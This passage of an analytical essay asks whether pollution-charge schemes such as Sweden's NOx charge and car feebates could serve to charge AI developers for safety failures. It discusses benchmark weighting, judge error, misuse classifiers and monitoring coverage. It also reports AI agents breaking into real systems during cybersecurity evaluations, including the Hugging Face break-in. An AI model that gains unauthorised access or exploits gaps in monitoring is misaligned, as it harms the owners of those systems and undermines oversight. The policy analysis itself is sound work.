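Such decisions can determine which developer pays and which profits. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives test results for 20 models on AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. It combines these with estimates of how often people make each kind of request, taken from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. The table shows two models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3. A failure is any response that the judge did not count as a clear refusal.

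| Type of request | Share of all requests | Failures, Claude 3 Opus | Failures, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 17.2% | 20.7% |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 31.2% | 19.8% |
| Average with equal weights | | 14.9% | 17.1% |
| Average weighted by share of requests | | 28.9% | 19.8% |

Claude 3 Opus does better on three of the four types and on the simple average. But Llama 3 does better on sexual content, which is by far the most common type, so it has the better average when each type is weighted by how often people ask for it.

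Suppose that the two companies have equal output and that a refunded charge costs $100,000 per percentage point of failures. With equal weights, Meta pays Anthropic about $109,000, but if the weights are based on use, Anthropic pays Meta about $457,000, even though neither company has changed its model. Yu and colleagues write that adjusting for use preserves the ranking of models, but this is true only within each type of request.

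Weighting by use also treats every failure as equally bad. If one failure on self-harm counted as more than about 160 failures of any other type, the payment would again favour Anthropic. Helping someone injure themselves may well be that much worse than writing a sexual story, but people will disagree about the ratio, and none of these tests measures it.

Few benchmarks try to weigh severity. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail results. 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Scales from 1 to 5 were common, usually with no evidence that each step represented the same increase in harm. These scales are therefore ordinal, like the grades in the three-developer example. Scores that look more precise have the same problem. Yu and colleagues point out that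 halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to its users.

For some harms, there is a more basic objection than missing data. Faivre and Cen argue that it may be wrong in principle to price violations of privacy or acts of discrimination, because a price implies that a certain amount is acceptable from anyone who pays. A single score that included these harms would let a developer offset more discrimination with fewer insults. A regulator could avoid this by banning such conduct and leaving it out of the score, but the score would then no longer cover all of safety.

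### What could anchor the weights

A supporter of the charge can reply that global warming potentials are also conventions and can also reverse the ranking of two polluters. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a scale free of value judgements, since climate policymakers have managed without one.

Physics determines most of a gas's global warming potential. Laboratories measure how much heat the gas absorbs, and atmospheric scientists estimate how long it stays in the air. Governments then choose the period over which to count the warming, which changes methane's weight by a factor of about three. The calculation has uncertainties, but researchers can correct it when they get better measurements. A committee that decides how heavily to weight self-harm content relative to sexual content in an AI safety score has much less evidence to base its decision on.

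A single safety number could draw on some existing evidence. Developers can count how often people make each kind of request, although the counts vary by product and users. For familiar harms, other fields already have severity scales, such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale in trauma medicine. Harms can also be expressed in money, as Yu and colleagues try to do for copyright infringement. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo produced copyrighted material in 0.6% of attempts to get round its safeguards. They multiply this rate by rough estimates of how common such attempts are, how often an infringement leads to a lawsuit and how much courts award. For a service with 1,000 daily users, they estimate a cost of about $10,000 a year.

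They present this as an illustration of the method, accurate at best to the nearest power of ten. They use about $32,000 for the typical award, which is the average on a logarithmic scale. An expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few awards in the millions pull upwards. If awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high, and so is the yearly cost. This is also a favourable case, because courts have already put a price on the harm in hundreds of judgments. Nobody has comparable records for an AI system that helps to start an epidemic or escapes its developer's control, the harms that worry many supporters of a charge most.

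A composite score can still be useful without exact weights. Doctors assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which adds up ratings of five signs, such as pulse and breathing. Desai and colleagues note that these signs need not rise and fall together. The score helps staff judge how a baby is doing, and nobody has to pay in proportion to it. Stewart and colleagues likewise accept that a composite can rank models by overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. These include licences and pass marks, provided that people accept the weights. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) are more cautious. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, they recommend reporting a model's capability, its behaviour under attack and its developer's openness separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

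A regulator could follow that advice and set a separate charge for each kind of failure, much as France taxed sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides under one law. The rates would still act as weights. If the charge were $160 for a failure on self-harm and $1 for a failure on sexual content, the law would treat the first as 160 times as bad as the second. But legislators would have to set and defend these rates in public, whereas few people would notice the weights inside a benchmark's average. Each charge would also need only a count of one kind of failure, which has equal units and a true zero if the failures are similar enough to count as equals.

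## Can AI risk be added up across uses, models and firms?

A regulator that charges for failures has to add them up over every use of a model and then across all the firms, as Sweden does with kilograms of NOx. Kilograms can always be added, but the harm from NOx is only roughly proportional to the total, so 20 tonnes do roughly twice as much damage as 10. Most AI safety measures can't be meaningfully added because they are rates. If one model fails 2% of its tests and another fails 3%, the sum of 5% is not a meaningful failure rate.

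### Where a kilogram does its damage

A kilogram of NOx emitted upwind of a city reaches more people than a kilogram emitted in a forest. The harm also depends on the season, because NOx helps to form ozone, a lung irritant, mainly in warm, sunny weather.

Suppose each kilogram emitted does SEK 80 of damage if it comes from a plant near a city and SEK 20 if it comes from a remote plant. If each plant emits 10 tonnes, the damage is SEK 1 million. If the city plant emits 15 tonnes and the remote plant 5, the total is still 20 tonnes, but the damage is SEK 1.3 million. A charge of SEK 50 per kilogram collects SEK 1 million either way.

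An exact system would follow each plant's gas to the people who breathe it. Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, starts from Kenneth Arrow's idea of a separate market for each type of pollution, each polluter and each victim. Every such market would have only one buyer and one seller, so competition could not set the price. Montgomery's own solution was to issue permits for the concentration of a pollutant at chosen places, or receptor points. Krupnick, Oates and Van de Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, write the concentration at point j as a sum over all the plants:

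concentration at j = Σ dᵢⱼ·eᵢ

where eᵢ is what plant i emits and dᵢⱼ is the amount that one unit from plant i adds to the concentration at j. Emissions therefore still sum after allowing for location, but each kilogram needs a weight.

Montgomery proved that trading in these permits would meet the air-quality targets at the lowest total cost, regardless of who held the permits at the start. The regulator would not need to know what it cost any plant to cut its emissions. But Krupnick and colleagues point out that each plant would have to buy permits for every receptor point its gas reached. The weights also depend on the weather, the height of the chimney and the temperature of the gas, so new cleaning equipment can change them.

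The extra precision may not be worth this trouble. In a case study, Hahn (1981) found that separate markets for different receptor points saved little in abatement costs. Researchers have since produced much better weights. An article from the Cato Institute describes estimates of the damage per tonne for six pollutants from 10,000 American sources, based on a model of how emissions travel through the air, who is exposed, what illnesses result and what those illnesses cost. Fowlie and Muller (2013), in *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources*, estimated that weighting permits by damage in a large American trading programme would have left society worse off, because cutting emissions cost more than expected. This is weaker evidence against a weighted charge, which did better than weighted permits in their estimates.

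Sweden charges the same rate everywhere, while county authorities set emission limits for individual plants. Strict limits near cities could have made up for the uniform rate, but the limits seem to have done little. *Fiscal Federalism, Interjurisdictional Externalities, and Overlapping Policies* (Coria, Hennlock and Sterner, 2018) attributes most of the emission reductions to the national charge and finds no significant effect from the limits. A more likely reason the uniform rate was acceptable is that weighting it by location would have added work and disputes for an uncertain gain.

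### What a rate leaves out

Sweden's average of 176 kg of NOx per GWh is also a rate. The Swedish agency calculates it by dividing the plants' total kilograms by their total gigawatt-hours, not by adding their rates together. AI evaluations also produce rates, but the denominator is usually the number of test items, which is unrelated to how much people use the model.

Even the numerator can be hard to interpret. Despite its name, an attack success rate usually gives the share of goals that testers achieved, rather than the share of attempts that worked, according to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If testers may try n times to achieve a goal and each try has an independent probability p of success, the chance of succeeding at least once is

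1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 98%. A published comparison of two testing methods gave the first method 392 tries at each goal and the second only one. The methods scored 89% and 31% respectively, but these scores do not show which works better because the number of tries differed.

A regulator could require the same number of tries for every model, but the result would still depend on the number it chose. Suppose one model always fails on the same 20 out of 100 requests and never on the others, while another has a 20% chance of failing each time it is given any request. If the score is the share of requests that produce at least one failure, both models score about 20% after one try per request. After 49 tries, the first still scores 20%, while the second scores almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues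 saw a milder version of this when they tested Llama 2, an older model from Meta. Its score for a single try stayed near 20% under most settings, but its score over 49 tries rose as the settings made its responses more random.

The number of failures may also be a poor guide to harm. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt. The expected number of failures is 3.92 whether 392 people each try once or one person tries 392 times. For insults, the harm may be similar in both cases. For dangerous instructions, the harm depends on how many people obtain them, which is 3.92 on average in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

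### Mistakes by the judge

Many tests rely on an AI judge to decide whether a response is harmful. Let h be the share of real failures that the judge catches and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is p, the measured rate is on average

h·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (h − f)·p

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true failure rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. Yet the measured failure rate is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe responses, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system.

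In both cases h − f is 0.6, so a real improvement of one percentage point lowers the score by 0.6 points. A higher charge rate could correct for this, as it could for a chimney meter that reads low. A refunded charge would also cancel out f if f were the same for every firm, but here it differs by 14 points. If the two developers had equal output and the charge were $100,000 per percentage point, the second would pay the first $700,000 even if neither system ever failed.

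Such errors occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made the same mistake with other models.

A regulator could correct the score by having people check a sample of each model's responses to estimate h and f. This would work reasonably well for a failure rate near 50%. But for a true rate of 1 in 10,000, an error of 0.1 percentage points in f would be ten times as large as the rate.

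### Two meanings of a hallucination rate

A model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were true. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a hallucination rate based on difficult factual questions. The rate is the number of questions that a model answers wrongly, instead of admitting that it does not know, divided by the number that it does not answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November 2026, according to the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, the lowest in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

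GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of the questions correctly. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59 of the other 100. A second model answers 400 correctly and gives wrong answers to 60 of the other 600. They give almost the same number of wrong answers, but their hallucination rates are 59% and 10%.

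The rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model answers 100 questions wrongly and abstains on 300, its rate is 25%. If it is then trained to answer 200 of those 300 correctly, it still gives 100 wrong answers, but its rate doubles to 50%. A charge on this rate would penalise the developer for teaching its model more facts. Charging for the number of wrong answers would avoid this problem, and those numbers can be added up.

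When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for that model and 12.2% for its predecessor. Within about three hours it changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, as Fortune (2026) found in archived copies of the announcement. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate. The revision would have cut a simple tax on the new model's rate by about half. A refunded charge depends on differences between models, and the difference between these two changed only from 8.0 to 7.4 percentage points.

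### Turning a rate into an amount

A regulator can turn a rate into an amount by multiplying it:

expected harm = number of uses × failures per use × average harm per failure

If people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a month, one in a million goes wrong, and the average failure does $5,000 of harm, the expected harm that month is $500,000. The regulator can add this figure to next month's, or to another developer's. Yu and colleagues estimate copyright costs with the same kind of calculation.

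Developers can count uses from their own records, but they would have to agree on what a use is. It might be a one-line answer or a day's work by an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own. The agent has many more chances to fail. Developers would also need separate counts for different kinds of use, because medical advice and poems carry different risks.

The failure rate would have to come from ordinary use, because researchers choose the requests in test sets to provoke failures. To be 95% confident that fewer than one use in a million fails, a regulator would need to observe about three million independent uses without a failure, and a person or an automated judge would have to check every one.

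The average harm per failure is the hardest factor to estimate. Some recorded failures do no harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that a published test set treated as harmful. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in only one case, and in two it clearly would not have. A few disasters, meanwhile, may account for most of the harm. If one failure in 10,000 costs $50 million and the rest cost nothing, the average is $5,000. The chatbot in the example fails 100 times a month, so the regulator would wait more than eight years, on average, to see the kind of failure that determines the bill.

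Errors in the three factors also multiply. If each could be three times too high or too low, the true harm could be from about $19,000 to $13.5 million. The Swedish calculation multiplies two measurements, but the rules limit their systematic errors to 10% and 15%.

### When two models cause one harm

Once a regulator has estimates of expected harm, it can add them even if the events are connected, because E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y] whether or not X and Y are independent. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance per year of causing a separate loss of $1 billion. The expected total is $20 million a year, whether the models fail independently or share a flaw that makes them fail together.

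The sum does not show how likely the worst outcome is. The chance of losing $2 billion in one year is 1 in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but 1 in 100 if a shared flaw causes both. A government that considers one loss of $2 billion much worse than two separate losses of $1 billion would want to charge more when the flaw is shared.

Dividing responsibility for a single loss is a different problem. Criminals might steal $10 million by using one company's model to clone voices and another company's model to research their victims' families and finances. Neither model would have been enough alone. The table shows three ways to assign the loss.

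| Rule | Voice model | Research model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss that the model would cause alone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Loss that would disappear without the model | $10m | $10m | $20m |
| Equal shares | $5m | $5m | $10m |

Only the equal shares add up to the loss. They match the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages how much each participant adds over every order in which they could join. But the shares depend on who counts as a participant. If the criminals also needed a particular phone company, each of the three companies would be responsible for a third, and the AI developers' combined share would fall to $6.7 million. If instead the voice developer had split its product into two models, both necessary, a regulator that counted models would assign it two-thirds of the loss, while one that counted firms would still assign it half.

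Now suppose that either model alone would have been enough to cause the harm. The harm would still have happened if only one had been removed, so each developer could truthfully say that its model made no difference. If regulators accepted this argument from both, neither would pay.

One solution is to charge each developer for the whole loss whenever it could have prevented it. In the first case, the regulator would collect $20 million for a $10 million theft. This may look excessive, but a refunded charge returns the money. The trouble is that the refund weakens the incentive to prevent a shared harm. If a developer with a share s of the industry's output prevents the theft, it saves its own $10 million charge, but the pot shrinks by $20 million. Its net saving is

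$10m − s·$20m = $10m·(1 − 2s)

With 12% of output, the largest share any owner had in Sweden, the developer would save $7.6 million by preventing the theft. With half of the output it would save nothing, and with more than half it would lose money. If the developer alone had caused the harm, it would have saved $10m·(1 − s), where s is its share of output, which is $5 million at half of the output.

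All this assumes the regulator knows which models the criminals used. Each developer sees only part of the work, and each part may look harmless. Tests might find no failures in either model.

### Released models and thresholds

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that people need to run it. They then cannot take back the copies or count how often people use them. A power station cannot take back its NOx either, but it stops emitting when it shuts down, while copies of a model may remain in use after its developer has gone out of business.

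A regulator could charge once, at release, for all the harm it expects copies of the model to do. If it expects $30 million of harm in the first year, $20 million in the second and $10 million in the third, the charge would be $60 million, ignoring any discount for future harm. But if a rival is going to publish an equally capable model after a year, much of the later harm would happen anyway, and the first release might be responsible for only about $30 million. By the same reasoning, the rival's release would add little harm and should incur only a small charge, which would give developers a reason to wait for someone else to release first.

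Harm may also rise suddenly at a threshold, as happens with pollution. Minerals in the soil around a lake can neutralise acid rain for years, but once they run out, the same amount of acid does much more damage. Similarly, if an attack requires ten difficult steps, a model that helps with nine may be almost useless to an attacker who cannot manage the tenth. A flat charge per step would be too high for the first nine steps and far too low for the last.

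A limit suits this kind of harm better than a constant rate. Krupnick and colleagues proposed letting plants trade emission permits only if no receptor point would exceed its air-quality standard. An AI regulator could likewise set thresholds that no model may cross and charge for ordinary failures below them.

### What the refund could be based on

The regulator must also add up output in order to share out the refund. In Sweden, the shared unit is useful energy.

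Even useful energy is not equally important to every plant's business. In 1996, energy companies' plants emitted 289 kg of NOx per GWh, slightly less than the 300 kg predicted for cost-minimising plants. Pulp and paper plants emitted 336 kg, compared with a predicted 250 kg. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suggest that factories paid less attention to their boilers because energy was not their main product. They also mention that many energy plants were publicly owned.

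AI developers already count tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. But models use very different numbers of tokens to do the same work. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on a set of tests, but Gemini wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra 27,000. Gemini cost $1.99 per task at Google's half-price launch offer, and GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26. The table shows how the two companies would divide a $100 refund if they were the whole industry and their models completed the same number of these tasks.

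| Refund basis | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | $50 | $50 |
| Output tokens | $70 | $30 |
| Revenue, with Google's discount | $38 | $62 |
| Revenue, at Google's standard price | $55 | $45 |

The choice also affects the incentive to reduce harm, because a firm with a larger share of output gets back more of its own charge. In this two-firm industry, Google would face 30% of the rate if the refund depended on tokens, but 62% if it depended on revenue at the discounted price.

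Basing refunds on tokens would also penalise efficiency. On coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra used a third of the tokens its predecessor needed, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI would therefore have lost two-thirds of its refund for the same work. A developer could recover some of it by making its model write longer answers. For cheap models, the refund could exceed the price. Suppose tokens sell for an average of $20 per million and the charge raises 5% of the industry's revenue. Each million tokens then earns a refund of $1, whatever their price. A developer that had been selling tokens at $1 per million could give them away without losing income.

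Tasks are closer to what customers want, but they vary too much in size. Answering a question about a recipe and rewriting a large program could each count as one task. A regulator could weight tasks by difficulty, but it would need a stable scale. Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra at 61 on its index on 3 September 2026 and at 53 on 30 September, presumably because it had changed the tests.

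Revenue is the easiest of the three to add up. Accountants already audit it, and a dollar from a chatbot equals a dollar from a weather model. But refunds based on revenue favor high prices. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15% of the cost per task, so it would earn about 15% of the refund for similar work. A free chatbot without advertising would earn no refund, nor would a model that a developer used only for its own research. A developer that published its model's weights might pay for the harm done with every copy and receive almost no refund.

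The regulator would still have to decide which companies could join, whichever of these bases it used. Sterner and Höglund warn that firms may enter a refunded scheme just to collect the refund, and in Sweden the environmental agency decides who may take part. A company that makes a translation program could process billions of tokens, complete millions of tasks and earn large revenues, with hardly any dangerous failures. If it joined a scheme with the developers of general-purpose agents, it would receive money from those developers every year without having made anything safer.

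## Continuous metering and one-off tests

Car feebates have operated without continuous metering, although the argument against charging for AI risk rests on the assumption that a charge needs it. A feebate is a fee on products worse than a set level, used to fund a rebate on products better than it. France has had one for new cars since 2008. The amount depends on the grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) a car emits per kilometre in a laboratory test, and it does not change with the car's later emissions on the road.

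Continuous metering is therefore not strictly necessary. But new cars in the EU have also carried fuel meters since 2021, and their readings show how much accuracy a charge can lose by relying on a test.

### The test and the meter

Type approval is the official certification of a vehicle model. A car of that model runs on rollers through a fixed programme of speeds and stops while instruments measure its exhaust, and the result becomes the model's official figure. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, reports that under the EU's old test the gap between this figure and emissions on the road grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% for those from 2016. In 2017 the EU began to replace that test with one closer to ordinary driving.

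The new fuel meters record how much fuel a car has burned and how far it has travelled since it was new. Manufacturers collect these totals wirelessly or when a car comes in for repair, and inspectors have collected them at roadworthiness tests since 2023, according to the European Environment Agency's *Real-world emissions from cars and vans*. The meters do not measure CO2, but fuel use is almost as good as a reading from the exhaust pipe because a litre of petrol always produces nearly the same amount of CO2, about 2.3 kg.

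The European Commission published the first readings in *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024). The table gives the averages for cars registered in 2021. The gap is the percentage by which on-road emissions exceed the official figure.

| Type of car | Official figure (g/km) | On the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 145.3 | 179.8 | 23.7% |
| Diesel | 153.2 | 181.0 | 18.1% |
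| Plug-in hybrid | 39.6 | 139.4 | 252% |

These averages come from only 7% of the cars registered that year. Every new car with an engine had a meter, but most manufacturers sent in usable data for less than 5% of their cars. Ford's German company and Mercedes-Benz supplied over 40% of the final sample. The petrol and diesel cars in the sample were about 7% heavier than average, and heavy cars tend to have larger gaps.

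In data from about 8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023, Díaz and colleagues found a somewhat smaller gap for petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids. It was 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. For plug-in hybrids, the gap rose from 265% for 2021 registrations to 323% for 2022 and 401% for 2023, so the newest ones emitted about five times their official figures.

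### The assumption in the hybrid figure

A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery or on an engine. Its emissions depend on how often the owner charges it, which no laboratory can measure. The official calculation therefore uses an assumed share of battery driving, called the utility factor. If the car emits nothing on battery power, then

grams per kilometre = (1 − u)·g

where u is the share of the distance driven on the battery and g is what the car emits per kilometre when the engine is running. Suppose g is 180. If owners drive 78% of the distance on the battery, the car averages 40 g/km. If they drive only 23% on the battery, it averages 139. These are close to the official and road averages in the table, so a wrong guess about drivers could produce the whole gap even if the laboratory measured the car perfectly.

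The guess has also become less accurate over time. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Plug-in hybrids emit SIX TIMES more CO2 than official EU tests claim* that the campaign group T&E analysed data from 220,000 plug-in hybrids and found average emissions of 24 g/km in official figures and 145 g/km on the road. Compared with the Commission's first data, the official figure had fallen by about 40%, while emissions on the road had risen slightly. The EU began correcting the utility factor in 2025, and T&E (2025) expected a second correction in 2027 or 2028. Alvarez writes that European carmakers are lobbying to block it.

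### What the gap costs

Under a feebate of €50 for each gram per kilometre, the official figures for 2021 would leave the buyer of an average plug-in hybrid €5,285 better off than the buyer of an average petrol car. Based on the road figures, the difference should be €2,020, so the other €3,265 is a reward for battery driving that does not happen.

The Commission found that petrol cars' emissions on the road exceeded their official figures by an average of 10% to 32%, depending on the manufacturer. Two cars with an official figure of 140 g/km could therefore emit 154 and 185 g/km on the road. The feebate would treat them equally, although their road emissions warrant a difference of €1,540. The error would do little harm if every car exceeded its official figure by the same percentage, as with a chimney meter that always reads low.

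Average official emissions of new cars in the EU fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate from the readings that emissions on the road fell by only 15%. Nearly all of the reduction on the road came from battery-electric cars. Among cars with engines, official emissions fell by 16% and road emissions by 1%.

Many policies affected these figures, so they do not measure the effect of any feebate, but they do suggest which payments would have been worthwhile. A battery-electric car has no exhaust emissions, as the test correctly shows, so a rebate for buying one rewards a real difference. Most of the improvement among other cars occurred only in the laboratory, and governments paid for that improvement when they based taxes and subsidies on the official figures.

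Even an accurate figure in grams per kilometre would be a rate, so it would not reflect whether the owner drives 5,000 km a year or 30,000. A fuel tax accounts for distance because drivers pay for every litre. Governments use feebates as well as fuel taxes because they want to influence people when they choose a car, before there are any readings from the road.

Meter readings can still help correct test results. Under EU law, the Commission must consider adjusting each manufacturer's test results from 2030 if the gap between the two grows. Díaz and colleagues recommend lowering the emission targets of manufacturers whose gaps have widened, possibly from 2027. Such a correction needs readings from only a representative sample of cars. National authorities must also retest cars already in use, which would identify a model whose performance no longer matches its certificate.

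### Monitored and unmonitored days

Intermittent testing creates another problem if people know the test dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) measured this in the United States, where federal law limits the concentration of particles in outdoor air. Running a monitoring site every day cost about twice as much as running it every sixth day, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed many sites to follow the cheaper schedule and published the dates a year ahead.

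Zou estimated particle levels on days when the monitors were off from their effect on sunlight, using data from a satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning. He compared monitored days with the five days between them, using data from 2001 to 2013 for the areas around 1,193 sites. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a difference about as large as that between weekdays and weekends.

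Several checks support the conclusion that the schedule caused this. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Zou also followed the areas around 490 monitors that shut down. The gap there was about 2.1% while the monitors worked, and it closed afterward because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored.

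The monitors were accurate, but the days on which they ran were not typical. The gap between monitored and unmonitored days averaged 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and disappeared when the air had been clean. Counties that break the limits face costly restrictions on industry and can lose federal money for roads, so the bias was largest when the readings mattered most. Local governments appear to have contributed to it, since they were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day.

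A charge could produce a larger bias than a limit, because a plant saves money on every kilogram it removes, not only when it is close to breaking the law. If Sweden measured nitrogen oxides on one announced day in six and multiplied the result by six, removing a kilogram would save the operator SEK 300 on a measured day and nothing on any other day. The operator would then have good reason to run its cleaning equipment only on measured days.

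If the agency chose the days at random and kept them secret, the expected saving would be SEK 50 per kilogram every day, the same as under continuous metering. For a charge to work, firms must be unable to tell which of their emissions will count, and continuous metering achieves this by counting all of them. The EPA chose a fixed calendar partly because random days would have been harder to administer. More frequent measurement also helped. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou found signs of gaming at the sites far from a daily monitor.

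Continuous monitors have a weakness too, since operators can switch them off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas where shutdowns seemed to coincide with forecasts of bad air. Sweden discourages shutdowns by billing most missing hours at a surcharge.

### Tests before an AI model's release

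The evaluations a developer runs before releasing a model resemble type approval. They take place on known dates, under conditions the testers choose, and the results are then taken to represent how the product performs in everyday use.

A car changes little after approval, but a developer can update a model, connect it to new tools or change the instructions it follows. A model that only answers questions when it is tested may be sending emails and moving money a few months later. The first test provides little evidence about how it will handle those tasks. As with the hybrid's utility factor, the test can measure the model but has to assume how people will use it.

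The version that testers examine may also be more dangerous than the one customers get. When Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, they were running without their usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this was deliberate because the purpose was to evaluate the models. A high score in such a test overstates what an ordinary customer could do with the product. But a low score in another test may understate the danger, because millions of users will try things the testers did not think of. A regulator can correct the official figures for cars because they err in a known direction on average, whereas the direction of the error in AI tests can be unclear.

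These incidents also happened before or outside ordinary commercial use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity benchmark. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release as a product. A charge based on the evaluation scores of released models would have missed this break-in.

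Developers also use unreleased models for their own work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers how a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. For most kinds of misalignment it covers, the report judges this less likely to happen through external use than through use inside the company. A charge that began on the day of release would start too late for the risk that Anthropic considers greater.

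### Monitoring real use

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can examine what the model does for users. This is the closest AI equivalent to a chimney meter. People cannot read millions of conversations, so developers use automated classifiers to find the harmful ones.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic uses to detect misuse. After each response, the system prompts Claude to assess briefly whether the user has requested something potentially harmful, what kind of harm it is, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should look at the conversation. Zhang and colleagues compared these assessments with those of a stronger classifier. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest.

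The classifier performs well for a tool that helps people decide what to read, but its flags would be a poor basis for a bill without further checks. Suppose that a company handles a million conversations and one in 1,000 is harmful. The classifier would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, or 10,770 in total. If the company then halved the number of harmful conversations, the total would fall to 10,385, and a bill based on flags would fall by less than 4%.

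People could fix most of this by checking a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they checked 1,000, about 72 would be harmful, and the resulting estimate of the total would have a standard error of about 11%. That is close to the 10% error Sweden allows in a plant's concentration readings, so something like a meter is feasible for common kinds of misuse.

The harmful conversations that the classifier misses are harder to deal with. If it always missed the same share, the effect would be the same as lowering the charge rate, but classifiers improve. If Anthropic's detection rate for all harmful conversations rose from 78% to 94%, the company would record a fifth more harm even if its users behaved the same way. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Under a charge on detected misuse, that discovery would have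 increased Anthropic's bill, and a rival that had not looked as hard would have received part of the money.

The 78% is also relative to another classifier, so it leaves out anything that both miss. It measures how well Anthropic detects misuse, but a regulator would need the rate of misuse itself, calculated in the same way by every developer.

Developers also monitor what their agents do inside the company. Anthropic's monitoring includes automated reviews after the event and controls that block actions as they happen. A charge needs only the reviews, because it can be calculated afterward. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report with examples of unintended actions by Claude in evaluations and internal use. Calculating a rate of such actions would also require the number of tasks the agents carried out and the share that someone checked.

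Anthropic has proposed that leading developers measure and publish how well they oversee their agents. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it gives a snapshot of its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators verify them. A regulator could use such figures to see how much of an agent's activity the monitors cover. It would need to know this before interpreting a count of harmful actions, because a developer that monitors little of its agents' activity will find few of the harmful actions that occur. Sweden asks for similar information when it requires valid readings for two-thirds of each measuring period.

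The break-in at Hugging Face shows why coverage matters. OpenAI's current system for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running at the time. OpenAI says in its report, which Henry quotes, that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

### Use that nobody sees

Some AI use produces no readings. Developers cannot see what people do with copies of published models, and a business may run a model on private systems or have a contract that prevents the developer from keeping its conversations.

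Under a refunded charge, this unseen use would incur no charge, but it would also earn no refund if the regulator could not count it as output. Suppose the industry averages 1,000 failures per million conversations and the charge is $100 per failure. A developer has a million conversations on its public service, with 500 failures, and another million on private systems, with 1,500. If the regulator sees everything, the developer pays $200,000 and gets the same amount back. If it sees only the public service, the developer pays $50,000 and gets back $100,000, a net gain of $50,000.

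The developer therefore gains by leaving its riskier uses unmonitored and reporting its safer ones. It could do this without falsifying anything, by offering private systems to the customers whose work is most likely to go wrong. A high presumptive charge on unmonitored use, like Sweden's for plants with no meter, would remove that advantage, but the regulator would still need to estimate how much unmonitored use there was. Even the developer may not know how much copies of a published model are used.

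### Models that are harder to monitor

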